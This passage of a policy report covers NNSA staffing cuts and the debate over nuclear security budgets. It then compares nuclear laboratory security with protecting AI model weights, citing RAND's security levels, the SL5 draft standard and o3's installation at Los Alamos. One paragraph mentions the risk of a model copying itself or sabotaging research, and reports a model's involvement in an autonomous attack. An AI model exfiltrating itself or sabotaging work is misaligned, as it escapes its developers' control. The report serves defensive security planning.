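Federal staff are supposed to catch such problems, but the NNSA now has fewer of them. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the agency's federal workforce fell 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. It attributes the decline mainly to very limited hiring and to employees who chose to retire or resign.

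National security jobs were exempt from the government's hiring freeze, but the exemption made little difference. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), which details GAO's findings, reports 35 hires and 256 departures over four quarters. Staffing in occupations that the NNSA considers critical to its mission fell by 13.6%, faster than the workforce as a whole. Field offices at three of the sites that hold weapons-usable material lost about 21% of their staff at Nevada, 18% at Los Alamos and 15% at Y-12.

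NNSA officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight, including that of nuclear material security. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) has this as its headline finding. The 40% loss mentioned earlier was among the staff who do this oversight at one field office.

The agency had earlier played down the problem, with a spokesperson calling the reductions "manageable" in May 2025, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. That October a lapse in funding forced the NNSA to furlough about 1,400 federal employees, the first furlough in its history. Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* reported that about 400 federal staff stayed at work. Contractors kept working with far fewer officials to supervise them.

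In 2024, before the cuts, GAO found that the NNSA was already struggling to recruit and keep federal staff. About 1,800 federal employees then oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees, or roughly one for every 31. GAO now counts about 70,000 contractor employees, or one federal employee for every 40.

The appropriation for federal salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million, so lack of money does not explain the staff losses. The NNSA has requested $577.1 million for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, and its plan for 1,992 employees would return staffing almost exactly to its peak. Officials told GAO that they hoped technology and AI would make the remaining staff more efficient, but few employees have the expertise and there are limits on using AI with classified information.

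The guards and fences are still in place, and GAO's findings don't show that nuclear material is less secure than it was in 2024. But the cuts make it harder to know whether those protections work. Livermore's perfect score in 2007 suggests that the local federal offices did not always judge this well even when they had more staff. After that failure, GAO recommended better training for Livermore's federal security staff, whose office had no specific budget for training.

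### Whether to spend more or spend differently

The argument for spending more is that a stolen bomb's worth of plutonium could destroy part of a city, so even a very small chance of theft may justify a large guard force. POGO said in 2001 that DOE's inventory of nuclear material had grown by 30% since 1992 while its guard force shrank to about 3,500. POGO wanted more guards with better weapons, and a security budget that did not have to compete with weapons research. By March 2004 the force was back above 4,000, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Basic Protective Force Training Program* (2004).

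One argument against planning for the worst attack is that it has no natural limit, because someone can always imagine a larger group of attackers. The National Research Council wanted security at a reasonable cost and with little burden on the sites' main work. Its committee noted that costs had until recently been rising at unsustainable rates and that the new security requirements had made much of that work harder. The failures that actually happened, such as Y-12's broken cameras and the 2013 theft of personnel data, were often cheap to prevent.

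Failures that are cheap to fix are a weaker argument for cutting guards than they first appear. A site can repair its cameras and keep its guards, and most of these faults persisted because nobody was responsible for them, not because spending on guards left no money for repairs. Most failures are also bound to be small, since even one theft of plutonium would be unacceptable. No one can show that a large attack is as unlikely as critics of worst-case planning assume.

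The two camps disagree less than they seem to. POGO wanted to close unneeded sites and move material to fewer places, because guarding so many sites duplicated costs. The National Research Council's committee wanted to redirect resources and did not propose a lower total. The public evidence can't establish whether the whole budget is too large or too small, but it fairly strongly supports the view that DOE should spend more of that budget on finding out what works.

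Staffing one guard post for a year costs as much as nearly nine live tests, even if a test now costs twice what it did at Y-12 in 2003. A test that exposed unreliable radios or a bad plan could improve the work of every guard on the site, as long as the company that supplies the guards did not help write the test.

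## Whether nuclear laboratories are a fit reference for protecting AI model weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Several writers on AI policy have looked to nuclear security for ways to prevent such theft. The weapons laboratories offer useful methods, but their budgets are a poor guide to what an AI developer should spend.

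The most direct proposal comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the government to build and own extremely secure AI data centers and run them with private partners, "similar to DOE national laboratories". The full-scale centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. Smaller pilot centers would come first and would run finished models but not train new ones.

Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that governments have kept nuclear weapons safe from thieves while keeping them ready for use, so strong security need not make a valuable thing unusable. Brundage wants "guns, guards, and gates" at data centers, but only for the few models that justify the trouble. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) starts from wartime Los Alamos, where scientists lived on site and officials monitored their contact with the outside world, and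 calls it doubtful that today's engineers would accept such conditions.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of this debate uses a scale from RAND (2024), a research organization that interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defenses should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
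| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

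RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. For SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for top secret intelligence. An intelligence agency's secure rooms are therefore a closer model for SL5 than a plutonium vault, though the weapons laboratories have both.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some thought SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. The levels summarize expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether a developer that follows the SL5 list would keep out a determined state.

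Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated that in May 2025 most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*).

### What the SL5 standard takes from government practice

In March 2026 the task force completed a first draft of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attack equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This assumption serves the same purpose as DOE's design basis threat, but it is public, and no law requires a company to defend against such an attack.

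The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse the whole document.

| Control in the SL5 draft | Nearest practice at weapons laboratories |
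|---|---|
| Five levels of vetting, using a private version of the government's clearance form | L and Q clearances, Human Reliability Program |
| A network with no outside connections | Classified networks that stay off the internet |
| "Weight enclaves", smaller isolated zones for the weights | Stricter access rules for the most sensitive weapon data |
| Shielded rooms with alarms and interlocking doors | Secure areas with alarms and guarded entrances |
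| Screening of training data for hidden attacks | Checks of incoming files for malicious code |
| A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave | No close counterpart |
| Chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor | No close counterpart |

At least two authorized people must be present in the secure rooms at all times. The National Security Agency introduced a similar rule for sensitive tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files, according to AI Frontiers.

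The limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. Such a limit would do little to protect weapon secrets, because the most important facts about a warhead can fit in a short document or a conversation.

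The limit works only if a model's normal output is much smaller than the model itself. Suppose a popular service produces a trillion tokens a day, each about three-quarters of a word. At four bytes per token, that is four terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. If 100 enclaves shared the work, each would send out 40 gigabytes a day, and a thief using one enclave's entire capacity would need 50 days to copy the model. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would be very effective and cause little disruption, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

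The chip requirements will be harder to meet quickly. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Current Nvidia chips partly depend on that computer's main processor for protection, and their makers do not claim to stop physical attacks. Developers have to agree on such features with chip companies years before the chips go on sale.

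A model might also try to copy itself or sabotage research, a danger no weapon design poses. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific defenses to later versions. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that one of OpenAI's models was involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks before the company offered its latest models for government work.

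### Weights, plutonium and weapon designs

| | Plutonium | Weapon designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief take it and leave the original? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What else does the thief need? | A bomb design and skilled builders | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Computers and knowledge of the model's structure |
| How long does it stay valuable? | Indefinitely | Decades | Probably months to a few years |
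| Who uses it? | A small, vetted workforce | Vetted designers and plants | The developer's staff and, indirectly, its customers |

Model weights are much more like the weapon codes that Wen Ho Lee copied onto tapes than like plutonium. An inventory cannot reveal copying, but keeping fewer copies helps. Los Alamos reduced its number of classified disks, and RAND considers limiting the copies of weights necessary for most other protections.

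Brundage's evidence of successful nuclear security is that nobody has stolen a weapon and destroyed a city. But the record of protecting secrets is more relevant to model weights than the record of protecting objects, and it is worse, since China obtained classified information about US warheads.

In one way, model weights need more protection than weapon designs. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs nuclear material to build the weapon, while someone who steals a model's weights needs mainly computers to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

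Weights also lose their value faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost $125 million two years later, so a rival that can wait has less reason to steal the weights.

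An old model can still help someone attack a computer network after a better model comes out, but guarding the old one achieves little once many groups can build an equivalent. A developer might therefore need very strong protection for a model's first year or two, whereas DOE has to guard its plutonium for as long as the plutonium exists.

The greatest difference from nuclear laboratories is that AI companies sell the use of their models. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one.

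The SL5 draft largely avoids this problem because the public cannot reach any part of its protected network. It is mainly for a company whose models do much of its AI research and are worth more used internally than sold. A developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would need further protections, which RAND said in 2024 still required research.

### Different attackers and different powers

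DOE's security spending goes mainly to defenses against armed terrorists. A developer of advanced AI has more to fear from foreign intelligence services, which could recruit an employee, tamper with a supplier's software or break in over a network. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, so data centers need some guards. But a developer that split its security budget between guards and cybersecurity as DOE does would probably leave its weights exposed.

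Some attackers would rather damage a model than steal it. Thiergart argues that this danger would grow if China caught up with the United States, since each side could gain by sabotaging the other's research. The NNSA has a similar concern about tampering with warheads.

The government has powers that a company lacks. It can classify information, check applicants against its own records, give guards limited powers of arrest, and prosecute people who reveal nuclear secrets. A company can fire an employee, sue, or ask prosecutors to bring a case over stolen trade secrets, but it cannot classify its files.

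Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has built-in limits. Their version of the clearance form relies on information companies can lawfully obtain, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor staff. The draft suggests companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear companies, as a precedent for changing employment law to allow stricter screening.

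Ordinary government clearances would exclude many of the people who build AI models. By one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, although some may since have become US citizens. AI companies could lose essential staff under a ban on Chinese citizens like the one at the weapons laboratories. Thiergart also considers US clearances too slow for the industry.

Nevo answers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most employees never need to read the weights directly. They can use the model through software that does not let them copy it. This is a good answer for the weights, but it does not protect the knowledge of how to build the next model.

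### Slower work and leaking know-how

Strict security also slows research, which harms AI companies more than it harms weapons laboratories. Los Alamos eventually made up most of the delays from its ten-month restart after the 2004 shutdown. Brundage estimates that no leading AI company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a ten-month interruption would erase the leader's advantage.

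AI engineers who dislike the rules can also leave for a competitor. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the government tried to send them to rural North Dakota. Weapons designers have far fewer other employers.

Know-how is even harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which AI techniques can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. At the highest levels of protection, companies would have to divide researchers into isolated groups and restrict their travel and communication. Secrets can also leak from weapons laboratories through conversation, as Peter Lee's case showed.

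Thiergart thinks that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they divided up information as strictly as secret government programs do. Brundage would protect some techniques for a while but concentrate on the weights. Brundage argues that techniques are useful only to someone with enough computing power, and that governments can control computers more easily than ideas.

How well protecting model weights works depends on the thief. A criminal group that steals a training technique probably can't afford to use it, so protecting the weights removes most of the danger. A large state with its own data centers could use the technique to train a comparable model, so protecting the weights would only delay it.

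### Why a budget share transfers badly

The NNSA's 2027 budget request allocates 4.8% of weapons spending to Defense Nuclear Security, or 6.4% with cybersecurity. Suppose an AI developer spends $40 billion a year, $32 billion of it on computing. At the same shares, its security budget would be $1.9 billion, or $2.6 billion with cybersecurity.

A better method is to start with what the developer has to protect. Suppose it has 6,000 employees and keeps its most valuable weights at five sites. The next table uses the NNSA's costs for guards and physical equipment, and the other figures are invented.

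| Item | Assumption | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 20 round-the-clock posts at each site, at $1.5 million per post | 150 |
| Barriers, alarms and cameras | $30 million per site, about the NNSA average | 150 |
| Security engineers and network monitoring | 600 people at $400,000 each | 240 |
| Vetting and insider threat work | $10,000 per employee | 60 |
| Outside testing | Mock attacks on buildings and networks | 50 |
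| Hardened buildings and equipment | $2 billion in extra costs, spread over ten years | 200 |
| Total | | 850 |

The $850 million total is 2.1% of the developer's spending, less than half the amount the lower NNSA share would give. Most of the gap comes from the cost of computing. If the developer bought another $20 billion of chips and electricity for the same five sites, the 4.8% share would add $960 million to its security budget, even though the developer would have no more entrances to guard and hardly any more people to vet.

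Leaving out computing doesn't solve the problem, because the two shares of the remaining $8 billion come to $384 million and $512 million, well below the estimate. The NNSA's own sites also differ widely. Applied to the developer's full budget, including computing, Kansas City's 2.5% would produce a security budget of $1 billion, and Pantex's 13.4% would produce one of $5.4 billion.

The $850 million is a rough estimate, and its weakest part is the cost of hardened construction. If secure data centers cost an extra $10 billion rather than $2 billion, the total would rise to $1.65 billion a year, fairly close to the figure from the lower NNSA share. The similarity would be a coincidence, because the cost of a shielded data center does not depend on the cost of producing warheads.

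Neither method includes the cost of slower research. If security rules wasted 5% of the developer's $40 billion, the loss would be $2 billion a year, more than twice the estimated security budget. A developer might therefore save money by buying expensive software and chips that protect the weights without slowing researchers down.

A company could also easily meet a spending target without fixing its security weaknesses. Thiergart said some weights were still on researchers' laptops in 2025. A company could hire enough guards to reach 4.8% and leave the weights on those laptops, much as Y-12 paid for guards while some of its cameras stayed broken.

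### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Weapons laboratories already have to protect the weights of at least one advanced commercial model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced an agreement to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, with help from Microsoft. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to share it.

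In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The delivery resembled a shipment of nuclear secrets, and carrying the weights by hand avoided sending them over a network. The SL5 draft also requires encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves.

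Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that Venado moved to a classified network in August 2025, which gave the model access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. NNSA (2025) said only that the move happened "earlier this year", and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that the model was o3. If Vox's date is right, the weights arrived under armed guard and then spent about three months on a less restricted network before the move.

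Public accounts describe the delivery of o3's weights to Los Alamos in more detail than their protection afterward. On a classified network, the weights should benefit from isolation and cleared users. It is less clear who at Los Alamos can copy the files, whether Venado limits how fast data can leave, or what OpenAI may inspect. These details matter because the NNSA built its classified networks to protect government secrets, and a cleared administrator might be able to copy a company's model weights.

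Even perfect protection at Los Alamos would not have made o3 safe from theft, because OpenAI also ran the model for its customers, and a thief can target the least protected copy. The laboratory's copy also became outdated quickly. By August 2026, according to Kelley, OpenAI was offering its newer GPT-5.6 models for government work through a version of ChatGPT authorized under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving commercial cloud services. Under that arrangement, the weights can stay with the company while the government sends its data to the model.

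Little is public about what later partnerships require, including those under the $320 million Genesis Mission. CSIS found that public plans for such partnerships set out broad ambitions but no clear operating rules. It wants strict approval and identity checks for anyone who uses the laboratories' data, and it wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. The contracts may contain detailed security terms that the public plans omit.

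CSIS also warns that a spy who breaks into a shared system to steal commercial AI secrets might learn about nuclear weapons too. The United States could then mistake commercial theft for preparation to attack its nuclear systems and respond more forcefully. A partnership can therefore better protect a company's weights while creating new risks for the laboratory.

### What AI developers can learn from the laboratories

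The case for using the laboratories as a reference is that they have spent decades protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services while thousands of people worked with those secrets every day. Few private companies have comparable experience. The government also has legal powers that AI developers may need at the highest level of security. According to IFP, competition discourages companies from voluntarily spending enough on security, because a company bears only part of the harm a theft would cause and may fall behind if its rivals spend less.

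Critics can reply that the laboratories protect material better than information and do not have to serve customers or keep up with commercial rivals. They are also slow to build. Y-12 took more than five years to move a fence, while the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029. Brundage, who supports strong protection for weights, raises the most serious objection, warning that some traditional measures could destroy the lead they are supposed to protect.

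Both sides are partly right, and AI developers should adopt the laboratories' methods without trying to match the share of their budgets that goes to security. A developer can write down which attackers it expects to defeat, keep fewer copies of the weights, and make one manager responsible for fixing security faults. It can do this without moving engineers to a remote site or requiring every employee to get a government clearance.

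The laboratories' failures also make them a useful reference. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief approve its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives real assurance. Livermore received a perfect score months before its guards lost to mock attackers, which suggests it may not. IFP wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to lead realistic attacks on important AI systems every three months. If each exercise cost $10 million, four a year would fit within the invented budget's $50 million for outside testing.
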